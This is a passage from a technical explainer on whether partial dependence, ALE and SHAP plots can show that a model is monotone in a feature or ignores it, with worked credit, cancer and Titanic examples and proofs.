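Raising y from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the prediction but lowers y's observational SHAP value by 24. In these data, x is always 1 when y is 0. An x of 1 adds 100 to the prediction, and observational SHAP attributes part of that effect to y. The interventional SHAP value of y is y minus its average of ⅔, so it rises by 1. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that the observational version could lead a reader to conclude that a monotone model is not monotone.

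They also point out an extreme case, in which an analyst estimates the conditional averages directly from the data and every value of every feature is unique. Any one feature's value then identifies the row, so all the features get the same SHAP value, which is the prediction minus the average prediction, divided by the number of features. The dependence plot is therefore a rescaled plot of the predictions against the feature, with the same flaw as a marginal plot. For the model x₁ − 3x₂, where x₂ is close to x₁, the SHAP values of x₁ fall by about 1 for each unit increase in x₁, although raising x₁ alone by one unit raises the prediction by 1.

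Observational and interventional SHAP can produce different dependence plots for the same model. *Conditional expectation network for SHAP* (2023) compares the two for 1,000 randomly chosen cases from an insurance model, and the plots differ for the driver's age and for the bonus-malus level, which reflects past claims. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) recommends the interventional version for explaining a model and the observational one for exploring relationships in the data. A monotonicity check is about the model, so the interventional version is the better choice.

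Software for tree models doesn't always use interventional SHAP. According to *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022), TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm for trees, uses the interventional version by default when the analyst supplies a reference dataset. SHAP's *Census income classification with LightGBM* explains that without one, TreeSHAP infers the background from the number of training rows that reached each part of the trees. This version is called path-dependent SHAP. Mayer notes that it uses the same procedure as Friedman's fast method for PD curves, which can produce a dip for a monotone tree.

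Path-dependent SHAP values can fall for the same reason. Suppose a tree splits first on contract length and then on income. For short contracts it returns 0 for low incomes and 4 for high ones, and for long contracts it returns 1 and 5. A longer contract therefore adds 1 to everyone's prediction. Half of the training rows have short contracts. High earners make up 90% of those rows but only 10% of the rows with long contracts. When the algorithm knows only the contract length, it returns 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 for a short contract and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 for a long one, and the overall average is 2.5. When it knows only that income is low, it returns 0.5. The SHAP values of contract length for a low earner are then

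short contract: ½ (3.6 − 2.5) + ½ (0 − 0.5) = 0.3

long contract: ½ (1.4 − 2.5) + ½ (1 − 0.5) = −0.3.

The SHAP value falls by 0.6 while the prediction rises by 1. Anyone using demand monotonicity with a tree model should therefore supply a reference dataset and confirm that the software uses the interventional version of SHAP.

### Rising points can hide falling predictions

Even with interventional SHAP, rising points don't show that a model is monotone. Suppose that the prediction rises by 1 per unit of a feature for 90% of people and falls by 0.5 for the other 10%, and that a second feature records which group a person belongs to. The PD curve has a slope of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.85. Each person's SHAP slope is halfway between this average and the slope of their own prediction:

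majority: ½ × 0.85 + ½ × 1 = 0.925

minority: ½ × 0.85 + ½ × (−0.5) = 0.175.

The plot shows two rising lines that cross at the feature's average value. Their different slopes correctly suggest an interaction, but neither line shows that predictions fall as the feature increases for 10% of people. For a member of that group, a one-unit increase in the feature raises its own SHAP value by 0.175 but lowers the second feature's SHAP value by 0.675, so the prediction falls by 0.5. The first feature's plot shows only the increase, because the decrease is hidden in the second feature's plot.

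A SHAP plot still shows many violations that a PD curve misses. In the earlier credit example, the slope is 1 for 80% of applicants and −2 for the rest, which gives the PD curve a slope of 0.4. If one other feature identifies the groups, the SHAP slopes are 0.7 for the majority and −0.8 for the minority, so the minority's points form a clearly falling line.

In general, suppose that predictions fall by d per unit for a share p of people and rise by u for everyone else. The minority's SHAP values still rise as long as

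d/u < (1 − p)/(1 + p).

The corresponding condition for the PD curve has p instead of 1 + p in the denominator. The table below shows how large the fall can be, relative to the others' rise, before it is visible in each plot.

| Share of people whose predictions fall | Largest fall hidden by the PD curve | Largest fall hidden by the SHAP plot |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 times the rise | 0.98 times the rise |
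| 10% | 9 times | 0.82 times |
| 20% | 4 times | 0.67 times |
| 50% | 1 time | 0.33 times |

The SHAP plot can hide larger falls when the group depends on a combination of features. Suppose the 10% are people who have all three of a set of independent characteristics, each of which about 46% of people have. The slope of a person's own prediction now has a weight of only ¼, and the rest of the SHAP value comes from averages that include many people whose predictions rise. With the same slopes of 1 and −0.5, the minority's SHAP slope increases from 0.175 to about 0.33, and the plot can hide falls of up to about 1.25 times the others' rise.

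Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, plotted a heart disease model's interventional SHAP values of age for one patient and the 50 most similar patients in the data. The values appeared to rise with age. But when they varied only the first patient's age, the predicted risk fell with age. They explain that the SHAP values of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, can also change with age, and a plot for age doesn't include those changes. A doctor could therefore wrongly conclude from the plot that the model would predict a higher risk if the patient were older.

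Günther and colleagues suggest adding a band to the plot to show the largest and smallest changes in prediction as the age of each patient in the group varies. If the band is wide, the SHAP values don't describe how predictions change with age. The band is useful because it compares the model's predictions for the same patients at different ages, as a check of monotonicity must.

### A credit model with a missed violation

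Chen tested the two attribution methods on a neural network with one hidden layer of ten units. The network used nine features from a public dataset of borrowers to predict serious payment delays. Given a random borrower who later fell seriously behind and one who didn't, it ranked them correctly about 80% of the time. The attribution baseline was zero for every feature.

One borrower had been at least 90 days late three times, 60 to 89 days late once and 30 to 59 days late once. Chen added a second delay of 30 to 59 days and left everything else unchanged. The predicted probability of default should have risen, but it fell by 0.015. The baseline Shapley value for the number of 30-to-59-day delays still rose, so it did not reveal the monotonicity violation.

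The formula shows how this can happen. The borrower had no mortgages, which matches the baseline of zero, so only eight of the nine features affect the calculation. When the Shapley value changes, the change in the borrower's own prediction gets a weight of only 1/8. The rest of the weight goes to changes in the predictions for artificial borrowers with some features set to zero, such as one with no other late payments. Across these artificial borrowers, an extra delay must have raised the predicted risk enough to outweigh the fall in the real borrower's prediction.

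The fall in the prediction itself proved that the model violated monotonicity. The feature's integrated-gradients share fell too, but Chen points out that this doesn't prove a violation, because the share can also fall in a monotone model.

Integrated gradients did establish a different violation. A 90-day delay is more serious than a 60-day delay, so one more 90-day delay should always raise the risk by at least as much as one more 60-day delay. Chen proves that in a model with this property, integrated gradients never gives the more serious feature a smaller share per delay. It gave the more serious feature a smaller share per delay in the network, so the network lacked the property. Baseline Shapley values showed a similar pattern, but they can do so even when the model has the property. For the function log(1 + 10x₁ + 9x₂) at (4, 1), they give x₁ about 2.7 and x₂ about 1.3. Per unit,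 x₁ gets about 0.7 and x₂ about 1.3, although x₁ has the larger effect at every point.

Chen's experiment shows that a Shapley value can miss a violation in a trained model, but it covers only one borrower and one network, so it can't show how often this happens. Chen concludes that explanations can help with debugging but aren't fully reliable, and that it would be better to start with a monotone model.

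### Both mistakes in a cancer model

Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, trained boosted trees on data from 435 patients in a British trial to predict whether bladder cancer would return. They trained one version without constraints and another that had to be monotone in seven features, so that a worse value could never lower the predicted risk.

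They then tested each patient directly by moving one feature at a time to the next-worse value in the data and checking whether the predicted risk fell. They also counted what they call SHAP violations and calculated the rank correlation between each feature and its SHAP values. A correlation of +1 means the SHAP values always rise with the feature. The results for five of the features were as follows.

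| Feature | Risk fell, no constraints | SHAP violations, no constraints | Rank correlation, no constraints | SHAP violations, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carcinoma in situ | 90.2% | 99.7% | −0.66 | 0.0% |
| Tumour stage | 74.3% | 94.7% | −0.85 | 2.1% |
| Age | 40.0% | 38.9% | +0.34 | 10.8% |
| Tumour diameter | 26.6% | 10.8% | +0.87 | 5.5% |
| Number of tumours | 19.7% | 8.4% | +0.84 | 4.5% |

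Abbas and colleagues say that SHAP could not detect the model's reversed effects. This is true of the usual importance ranking, which ignores direction, but a dependence plot could have revealed the problems with carcinoma in situ and tumour stage. The risk fell in most tests of these two features, and their SHAP values also pointed the wrong way.

The plot would have been much less helpful for tumour diameter. The correlation for diameter was +0.87, close to the +0.92 in the constrained model, yet a larger tumour lowered the predicted risk in more than a quarter of the tests. For the number of tumours, the correlation was +0.84, and the largest fall in predicted risk was 11.9 percentage points. Based on the formula, we would expect high correlations like these when predictions fall in only a minority of cases.

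The constrained model shows the opposite mistake, false alarms. The direct test found no falls, as the constraints guarantee, but 10.8% of the SHAP comparisons for age still counted as violations. The study's main text doesn't specify the SHAP version or the exact definition of a violation. With interventional SHAP, the false alarms could come from comparing different patients, but not from raising one patient's age alone. With path-dependent SHAP, which TreeSHAP uses when it has no reference dataset, they could come from either.

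## Do flat curves or near-zero SHAP values show that a model ignores a feature?

A flat PD or ALE curve does not show that a model ignores a feature, and neither do SHAP values of zero for every row in the data. But if the feature's SHAP values are zero for every combination of feature values in the extended support, the model does ignore the feature there. This guarantee requires the SHAP values to be zero even on the unrealistic inputs that make other summaries misleading.

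### What indifference requires

A model is indifferent to a feature if changing that feature alone never changes the prediction. Developers want indifference when they hope to drop an input that is expensive or intrusive to collect. It also matters when the law forbids a lender to use a protected attribute, such as sex.

*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) compares definitions of an irrelevant feature. In two of its examples, x₁ and x₂ are always equal, so the models x₂ and ½x₁ + ½x₂ give the same prediction for every real input. Both models are indifferent to x₁ on the data support, because no two real inputs differ in x₁ alone. Only the first model is indifferent to x₁ on the extended support, which includes inputs where x₁ and x₂ differ. For example, raising x₁ from 0 to 2 while x₂ stays at 0 raises the second model's output from 0 to 1.

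A developer can drop a single feature if the model is indifferent to it on the data support. But the model ½x₁ + ½x₂ is indifferent to each of its two features on that domain, and dropping both would leave nothing to predict from. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that if a model is indifferent to each of two features on the extended support, the developer can drop both. Their proof changes the features one at a time, and the intermediate input, with only one feature changed, always belongs to the extended support.

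### Flat PD and ALE curves

If a model is indifferent to a feature on the extended support, all its ICE curves are flat, and so are the PD and ALE curves. A curve that isn't flat therefore shows that the model is not indifferent. But PD and ALE curves can also be flat when the model isn't indifferent, because opposite effects can cancel. One example is the model x₁(2x₂ − 1), where x₁ is −1 or 1, x₂ is 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally likely.

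| x₁ | x₂ | Prediction | SHAP value of x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The average prediction is 0 at both values of x₁, so the PD curve is flat. The ALE curve is also flat because the features are independent. Yet changing x₁ alone changes every prediction by 2. If x₁ records an applicant's sex and x₂ records whether they own a home, the model favours one sex among owners and the other among renters.

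The SHAP values do show that the model uses x₁. Both features have flat PD curves at zero, so the SHAP value of x₁ in each row is 0.5 or −0.5, half the row's prediction. A trend line through the dependence plot would still be flat, so the evidence is in the vertical scatter.

In practice, a sample rarely splits so evenly. Raskutti and colleagues simulated an outcome that was three times the sum of three products, x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆, with 12 further features that had no effect. Every feature averaged zero, so the exact PD curves were flat for all 18. A score based on the variance of each PD curve still separated the six relevant features from the others, probably because they applied the method to the true formula, not a trained model. With the true formula, the 12 irrelevant features score exactly zero, while a relevant feature gets a small slope because the feature it is multiplied by doesn't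 average exactly zero in the sample. With 500 rows that slope is typically about 0.1, although for a single row it is often around 3. A trained neural network usually gives every feature at least a little weight, so a slope of 0.1 could come from a feature that hardly matters or from one whose large effects nearly cancel.

### Zero SHAP values for every row

Averaging absolute SHAP values prevents positive and negative values from cancelling. The aggregate SHAP value of feature j over n rows is

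(1/n) × [|φⱼ(row 1)| + |φⱼ(row 2)| + … + |φⱼ(row n)|].

In the example above, this measure is 0.5, while the plain average is 0. Bhattacharjee and colleagues list ten recent scientific papers that use it, including one that picked 4 of 32 variables in wastewater treatment plants to examine more closely. They report that researchers often mention the measure as a way to discard features but are careful about doing so.

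Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed a model with two features whose data lie on a ring. On the ring, the model's output clearly varies with the first feature, but that feature's interventional SHAP value is zero at every point. To find the model, they divided the plane into a grid with one output per cell. SHAP values are weighted sums of these outputs, so requiring them to be zero on the ring gives a set of linear equations. Linear programming, a standard optimization method, can then search for outputs that satisfy the equations and still differ between two cells with the same second feature. This works because the outputs off the ring, where there are no data, can be adjusted too.

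A smaller example can be checked by hand. A lender has four applicants. One is young and one is middle-aged, and neither is retired. The other two are older and retired. The table shows the model's score for every combination of age group and retirement status. Italics mark the combinations that never occur among the applicants.

| Age group | Not retired | Retired | PD curve for age |
|---|---|---|---|
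| Young | 1 | *−3* | −1 |
| Middle-aged | −1 | *3* | 1 |
| Older | *0* | 0 | 0 |

The average prediction is 0, and so is the PD curve for retirement at both of its values. The SHAP value of age is therefore half the PD value for the age group plus half the applicant's own score:

young: ½ × (−1) + ½ × 1 = 0

middle-aged: ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0

older: ½ × 0 + ½ × 0 = 0.

The aggregate SHAP value of age is zero, but the young applicant scores 2 points more than an otherwise identical middle-aged applicant. The scores for young and middle-aged retirees, who don't exist in the data, exactly offset this difference in the SHAP calculation. Someone could arrange this on purpose. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that Slack and colleagues used SHAP's reliance on inputs absent from the data to make an unfair algorithm look fair in 2020.

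SHAP values for a single prediction can also mislead by giving a nonzero score to a feature that has no influence on that prediction. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2025) reports that earlier work found classifiers in which such a feature gets a higher score than the feature with the most influence. The model must use the feature for other inputs, because the interventional SHAP value of a feature it never uses is always exactly zero.

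### Zero SHAP values on the whole extended support

In the age example, age has a SHAP value of −2 for a young retiree and 2 for a middle-aged one, so SHAP values at points outside the data show that the model uses age. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a feature's interventional SHAP value is zero at every point of the extended support if and only if the model is indifferent to the feature there. Checking the values across the extended support can therefore either certify or refute indifference there.

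One direction is easy. Each term in the SHAP formula compares inputs that differ only in the feature, so if the model ignores the feature, every term is zero. For two features, the other direction takes a few lines. If the SHAP value of x₁ is zero for every combination, the formula rearranges to

f(x₁, x₂) = PD₂(x₂) + average prediction − PD₁(x₁).

Averaging both sides over x₂ turns the left side into PD₁(x₁) and the right side into a constant minus PD₁(x₁). So PD₁ must be constant, and by the original equation, f depends only on x₂.

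The averaging step applies the equation to every combination of x₁ and x₂ values, including pairs that never occur. The step fails if the equation holds only for real rows, as the age example shows.

With more features, Bhattacharjee and colleagues split the SHAP formula into two sums, one of terms where the feature is known and one of terms where it isn't. The second sum can't depend on the feature. If the SHAP value is always zero, the two sums are equal, so the first can't depend on the feature either. The first sum contains the model's prediction, weighted by 1/d where d is the number of features, and averages of predictions. The hard part is proving that these averages can't cancel the prediction's dependence on the feature.

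Observational SHAP, which stays within the data, can't provide this guarantee. Suppose one model gives a point to retired applicants and another gives a point to older applicants. Both models give the same scores to all four people in the lender's data, so their observational SHAP values are the same. In both models, age gets 0.25 for the older applicants and −0.25 for the others, even though the first model never uses age. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) makes the same point with the model f = x₁, where a correlated feature x₂ has nonzero observational SHAP values but interventional values of zero.

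### Small values and the shuffling procedure

Nobody can check every combination in a large extended support. If the 23 features in the FICO data had only ten values each, there would be 10²³ combinations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore propose sampling from it, which takes three steps:

1. Shuffle each column of the data independently, including the column for the feature in question.
2. Calculate SHAP values for the shuffled rows, also using the shuffled rows to fill in unknown features.
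3. Average the absolute SHAP values of the feature.

Shuffling keeps the values in each column but removes the dependence between columns. If the lender had many applicants in the same proportions, about one in eight shuffled rows would describe a young retiree and another one in eight a middle-aged retiree. Their SHAP values of −2 and 2 would raise the aggregate value for age from 0 to about 0.5.

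The theorem for small values covers models whose predictions lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the exact aggregate SHAP value, calculated and averaged over the shuffled distribution, is at most ε. Then some function g that doesn't use the feature satisfies

average of (f − g)² ≤ d²ε,

where the average is again over the shuffled distribution.

Hooker's functional ANOVA, which splits a model into parts for single features, pairs and so on, helps show why. After shuffling, the features are independent, so these parts are uncorrelated. SHAP divides each part equally among the features in it. For example, the model x₁(2x₂ − 1) has only one part, which involves both features, so each gets half of every prediction. A feature gets at least 1/d of any part that contains it, and because the parts are uncorrelated, they can't cancel when we average the squared SHAP values. So if that average is small, every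 part that contains the feature must be small too. Removing these parts gives g, the model with each prediction averaged over the feature's values.

This argument leads to a more useful bound than the published one:

typical size of f − g ≤ d × typical SHAP value,

where "typical" means the square root of the average square. The proof by Bhattacharjee and colleagues contains the same inequality, but then replaces squared SHAP values with absolute ones, which are much larger when the values are close to zero. For a model with 23 features, suppose we want to guarantee that dropping one of them typically changes predictions by no more than 0.01. The published bound requires an aggregate SHAP value below about 0.0000002, whereas the version with squares requires a typical SHAP value below about 0.0004. An analyst who wants to use this guarantee should therefore average the squares.

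### KernelSHAP and sampling error

For most models, calculating even one exact SHAP value takes a lot of computation. With 23 features, the formula compares predictions for about 4 million sets of the other 22 features. Most analysts therefore use KernelSHAP, which draws random sets of features, fills in the rest from the data and fits a linear regression to the resulting predictions. The regression coefficients are the estimated SHAP values. Musco and Witter (2025), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, note that KernelSHAP works well in practice but has no strong guarantee of accuracy for a limited number of model evaluations.

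Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoid this problem by proving a result about KernelSHAP itself. If its aggregate value on the shuffled data is at most ε, the bound becomes d²(ε + η), where η is the difference between the aggregate value from the sample and the value that KernelSHAP approaches as the sample grows. The bound holds whether or not KernelSHAP is close to the true SHAP values. But the theorem doesn't give the size of η for a given sample, so an analyst can't turn a result of, say, 0.0001 into a numerical guarantee. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite earlier evidence that η shrinks quickly as the sample grows.

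A shuffle can also miss the important combinations. With the lender's four applicants, one shuffle in six gives both "retired" labels to the older applicants again. That recreates the original data, and the aggregate value for age is zero.

*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) removes the estimation error from a neural network's SHAP values for individual rows. Its algorithm divides the sets of features into groups, calculates guaranteed limits on a feature's contribution within each group, and keeps splitting the groups until the limits on the SHAP value are as tight as required. It could prove that a feature's SHAP value for one row lies between −0.001 and 0.001, but certifying that the model ignores the feature would still require a SHAP value of exactly zero for every combination of feature values in the extended support.

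### What a small average can hide

The bound for small SHAP values limits only the average change in predictions, so predictions for a few people could still change a lot. It also averages over shuffled rows, which can include almost no one from a group that is common in the original data.

Suppose that half of a lender's applicants are men, and that the model uses sex only for people who have three particular characteristics. Among those people, men score 0.75 and women 0.25. In the real data, 1% of applicants have all three characteristics and nobody else has any of them. In the shuffled data, only one row in a million has all three. The exact aggregate SHAP value for sex is about 0.0013 on the original data and 0.00000025 on the shuffled data. Removing sex from the model would change very little for the shuffled rows, but it would change the scores of 1% of real applicants by 0.25. It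 is therefore worth calculating the aggregate value on both datasets and reporting the largest SHAP value in each.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues offer their procedure as a correction for people who already use aggregate SHAP values, not as the first choice for eliminating features. For a protected attribute with two values, a lender can switch the attribute in every row and compare the predictions. This takes two predictions per row and has no approximation error for those rows. If the lender can retrain the model, leaving the attribute out guarantees indifference without any test.

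### Features that a developer could drop anyway

An aggregate SHAP value well above zero shows that the model uses the feature somewhere on the extended support, but the feature may still be redundant. *MinShap* (2026) gives the example of a chain where X₂ is X₁ plus noise, X₃ is X₂ plus noise, and the outcome is X₃ plus noise. X₁ adds nothing once X₃ is known. But its Shapley value is ⅓ out of a total of 3 when contributions are measured by explained variance in the outcome, because X₁ is useful whenever the other two features are unknown.

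*MinShap* instead takes a feature's smallest contribution over all sets of other features, which is zero for X₁. But it can also give zero to features that matter. When Raskutti and colleagues tried the method on outcomes made of products of features, it gave zero to every feature, because each contributes nothing without the one it is multiplied by.

They also simulated pairs of nearly identical features that the model used equally. Methods that examine the model, including PD variance, rated both features in each pair as important. Retraining without one feature at a time gave every feature a low score, because the other feature in the pair could replace it. A developer deciding which data to collect can rely on the retraining result, but it doesn't show that the current model ignores either feature.

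### Protected attributes and their proxies

A model that doesn't use a protected attribute can still treat groups very differently. The model that gives a point to retired applicants never uses age, so the SHAP value of age is zero on the whole extended support. But retirement is a proxy for age in the lender's data, so every older applicant gets the point and nobody else does.

Raskutti and colleagues show that common fairness rules require different kinds of irrelevance. Demographic parity requires predictions to be statistically independent of the protected attribute, which the retirement model violates. Equalized odds requires independence only among people with the same actual outcome, so the retirement model might satisfy it if all the older applicants repay and all the others default. Neither rule tests how a prediction changes when one input changes and the others stay fixed.

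Some researchers consider observational SHAP better suited to this purpose because it gives credit to features that the model uses only indirectly. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes the disagreement: one side values this credit as a measure of the information in a feature, while the other finds it paradoxical to credit a feature that can't change the output. For the retirement model, observational SHAP gives age a value of 0.25 or −0.25, which could alert an auditor. But it would give the same values if the model used age directly, so the auditor couldn't tell from them which rule the lender has broken. Comparing the scores of real older and younger applicants tests demographic parity directly, and switching the age input tests indifference.

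## Under what assumptions does a summary settle the question?

A rising curve proves that a model is monotone if we already know that the feature doesn't interact with the others, or that it interacts too weakly to reverse the slope for any individual. We can't learn this from the curve itself, because models with very different interactions can have the same curve.

### Two models with the same curve

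Suppose h(Z) is a quantity calculated from the other features that averages zero over the population, and compare the models

f₁ = g(x₁)

f₂ = g(x₁) + c × x₁ × h(Z).

At x₁ = a, the extra term in f₂ is c × a × h(Z), which averages to zero. Both models therefore have the same PD curve, g(a), however large c is.

For example, let g(x₁) = 0.4x₁, and let h be 1 for half the population and −1 for the other half. The predictions of f₂ have slope 0.4 + c for one half and 0.4 − c for the other. If a single other feature determines h, the interventional SHAP values have slopes 0.4 + c/2 and 0.4 − c/2.

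| c | Slope of PD curve | Lowest slope in SHAP plot | Lowest slope of a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

With c = 0.6, predictions fall for half of the population while the PD curve and all the points in the SHAP plot rise. The PD curve has a slope of 0.4 for every c, and so does the ALE curve if x₁ is independent of the other features. But the model is monotone only if c is between −0.4 and 0.4.

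### Models without interaction

If the model is additive in the feature, it has the form f(a, z) = g(a) + k(z), and all the usual plots show the same function:

- The ICE curve for a row is g(a) + k(z), so every row's curve has the same shape.
- The PD curve is g(a) plus the average of k.
- The ALE curve adds up the slopes of g, which are the same for everybody, and so recovers g(a) plus a constant.
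- The interventional SHAP value is g(a) minus the average of g. Every difference in the Shapley formula has this value, whichever other features are known, and the weights add up to 1.

When the curve rises by 0.2 between two values of a feature, every prediction rises by 0.2 too. A rising curve therefore certifies monotonicity, and a flat one certifies that the feature has no effect on the predictions, even if the features are strongly dependent on each other.

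*Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2024) proves this agreement for PD, SHAP and a version of permutation importance. The paper leaves out ALE because the ALE estimate depends on the choice of bins. But for an additive model, the average change in a bin is exactly the change in g from one edge to the other. As long as no bin is empty, the ALE curve is therefore correct at every edge and only interpolated between edges.

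The model has to be additive on the artificial rows too. In the earlier example, the model returns −x₁ for all seven possible pairs of values, so it is additive on the data support, but its outputs for the two impossible pairs make its PD curve slope the wrong way. The proof by Laberge and colleagues therefore requires additivity on a rectangular domain that contains the data, such as the extended support.

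A generalized additive model (GAM) is a sum of functions that each use only one feature. A plot of one of these functions shows that part of the model exactly, with no detail lost to averaging. Because the model is additive, an analyst could check whether all of it is monotonic in income from a single applicant's ICE curve, provided that the grid leaves no gaps.

A model can also be additive in one feature while the others interact freely. The boosted-tree library XGBoost lets developers specify which features may interact. Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022) used this option in *REPID* to ensure that a test model contained only the interactions they had chosen. A lender could use the same option to keep income out of every interaction, and the PD curve for income would then apply to every applicant.

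### Log-odds and probabilities

A GAM that predicts default usually adds up contributions to the log-odds, L = log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of default. The software then converts the total to a probability with p = 1/(1 + e^(−L)). Since p rises whenever L rises, a model that is monotone on one scale is monotone on the other. A component curve that rises in log-odds therefore certifies that the predicted probability never falls as that feature increases.

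The size of the effect doesn't carry over in the same way. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 4.7% to 11.9%, but it raises 50% to 73.1%. A PD curve drawn in probabilities averages these different effects, so it may not match any applicant's curve. Its direction is still right for a GAM, because at each step everyone's probability moves in the same direction. A SHAP dependence plot in probabilities is less reliable because its points scatter and can fall even though the model is monotone, as in the earlier product model. It is therefore better to calculate SHAP values from the log-odds.

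If the model isn't additive in log-odds, partial dependence (PD) curves on the two scales can slope in opposite directions. Suppose increasing one feature has the following effects on two groups of equal size.

| | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0 | −1 | 50% | 26.9% |
| Group B | −6 | −4 | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| Average | −3 | −2.5 | 25.1% | 14.3% |

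The log-odds curve rises, so it would pass a check that risk never falls, but the probability curve falls, which proves that someone's predicted risk falls. A fall on either scale refutes monotonicity on both, so both curves are worth drawing.

### A limit on how much slopes differ

A model with interactions can also pass if we know how far individual slopes can depart from the average. Suppose that at every value of the feature, and for every combination of the others in the stated domain, the slope of the prediction is at most δ below the slope of the PD curve. Then

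slope of the prediction ≥ slope of the PD curve − δ.

If the PD slope is at least 0.4 everywhere and δ is 0.3, every prediction rises by at least 0.1 per unit, so the model is monotone. In the example with two models, δ equals c, so this test certifies the model with c = 0.3 but not the one with c = 0.6. The same argument works for trees, which have jumps instead of slopes, if the slope is replaced by the change from one interval between thresholds to the next.

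This condition is sufficient but not necessary. If all we know is that δ is no more than 0.5, a PD slope of 0.4 does not settle the question. The test also fails wherever the curve levels off, unless δ is zero there. Many sensible curves level off. Hall's plots of default risk, for example, are nearly flat once a customer is more than two months late.

It is easiest to get δ from the model's formula. Suppose a model is a GAM plus two terms, one for income and debt and the other for income and age. If both terms average zero at every income, and their slopes with respect to income never go below −0.2 and −0.1, then δ is 0.3. Each term has only two inputs, so an analyst can examine it completely.

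Another approach is to compare the model with an additive imitation, like the ones that Tan and colleagues built for their FICO network. Suppose the imitation is within ε of the model for every input. If its curve for a feature rises by more than 2ε between two values, then changing the feature from the first value to the second, with the other features fixed, raises the model's prediction for everybody. Tan and colleagues' imitations had a typical error of about 0.15 in log-odds. A rise of more than 0.3 would be conclusive if that were the largest possible error, but the largest error could be greater.

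### Why the H-statistic doesn't provide this limit

Friedman and Bogdan Popescu proposed a widely used interaction score, the H-statistic, in 2008. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, give the version for one feature against all the others:

H² = Σ [f(row) − PD₁(row) − PD_rest(row)]² / Σ f(row)².

Here PD₁ is the feature's PD curve, PD_rest is the average prediction when the other features are fixed, and all three functions are shifted to average zero. H² is the share of the variance in predictions that comes from interactions with the feature. It is zero if the model is additive in the feature.

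H² is an average, so a small value can hide a large violation in a small group. Suppose x₁ has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 and is independent of the other features. The prediction is x₁ for 99% of people and −x₁ for the other 1%, so the PD curve has a slope of 0.98. What remains after subtracting it is 0.02x₁ for the majority and −1.98x₁ for the minority, which gives

H² = 0.99 × 0.02² + 0.01 × 1.98² ≈ 0.04.

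An analyst could easily dismiss 4% as negligible, but certifying the model would require δ to be below 0.98, and here it is 1.98.

The score also depends on parts of the model that have nothing to do with the feature. If we add 3x₃ to the same model, where x₃ is independent and also has a variance of 1, the variance of the predictions grows from 1 to 10. H² drops to 0.004, although every slope with respect to x₁ stays the same. H² also measures how much the interaction changes the predictions, not how steeply. A ripple that changes one group's predictions by only a thousandth of a point hardly affects the score, but it can be steep enough to break monotonicity.

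Herbinger and colleagues tested the two-feature H-statistic in simulations with 30 repetitions. When the features' separate effects were small, the H-statistic was close to 1 for two interactions, even though one was twice as strong as the other. Raising the correlation between two interacting features to about 0.9 lowered their H-statistic. The H-statistic also uses predictions for impossible inputs, because it is built from partial dependence (PD) functions.

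An H² of exactly zero over all possible inputs would be more useful, because each prediction would then be the sum of PD₁, PD_rest and a constant. If two possible inputs differed only in x₁, their predictions would differ by exactly as much as the PD₁ curve does between those two values, so the curve would show whether the model is monotone in x₁ on the data support. But flexible models rarely score zero. Herbinger and colleagues trained a support vector machine on data with an independent feature that had no effect on the outcome, and that feature still scored above zero.

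### Splitting the data into groups

Several methods look for groups of rows in which the feature interacts less with other features, and draw a separate curve for each group. In the earlier credit example with the 80% and 20% groups, a method that finds the characteristic separating them draws one rising line and one falling line instead of the misleading average.

REPID (regional effect plots with implicit interaction detection) does this for PD curves:

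1. It subtracts each ICE curve's own average from the curve, so that only the shapes matter.
2. For every possible split of the rows, such as age below or above 40, it averages the curves on each side. It then adds up the squared distances between the individual curves and their side's average, over all rows and grid values.
3. It chooses the split with the smallest total and repeats the search within each side, until further splits bring too little improvement or the groups become too small.

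Herbinger and colleagues tested REPID on a random forest trained on 500 rows from the formula

0.2x₁ − 8x₂ + 8x₂ × [1 if x₁ > 0, otherwise 0] + 16x₂ × [1 if x₃ = 0, otherwise 0] + noise.

The slope with respect to x₂ is −8, 0, 8 or 16, each for a quarter of the population. The average is 4, so the formula's PD curve rises even though the outcome falls steeply for one quarter. REPID split the data first on x₃ and then on x₁, which produced the right four groups. Together, the splits removed 97.5% of the variation between the shapes of the ICE curves.

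If a group's curve falls, it refutes monotonicity by the same proof as for the whole population, because the curve is an average of real predictions. Splitting the population into groups can therefore expose violations that the overall curve hides. In a forest that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic, the overall curve for age falls until about 20 and then flattens. But for women who travelled in the upper classes or paid a high fare, predicted survival rises slightly until about 30. That rise would refute a requirement that predicted survival never increase with age, even though the overall curve is consistent with that requirement.

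A rising curve for a group certifies much less. Herbinger and colleagues prove that if the remaining sum of squared distances is zero, every ICE curve in the group has exactly the same shape as the group's curve. The group's curve is then enough to determine whether predictions are monotonic for those rows at the grid values. On the Titanic data, though, the splits removed only 64% of the variation, so this condition was not met.

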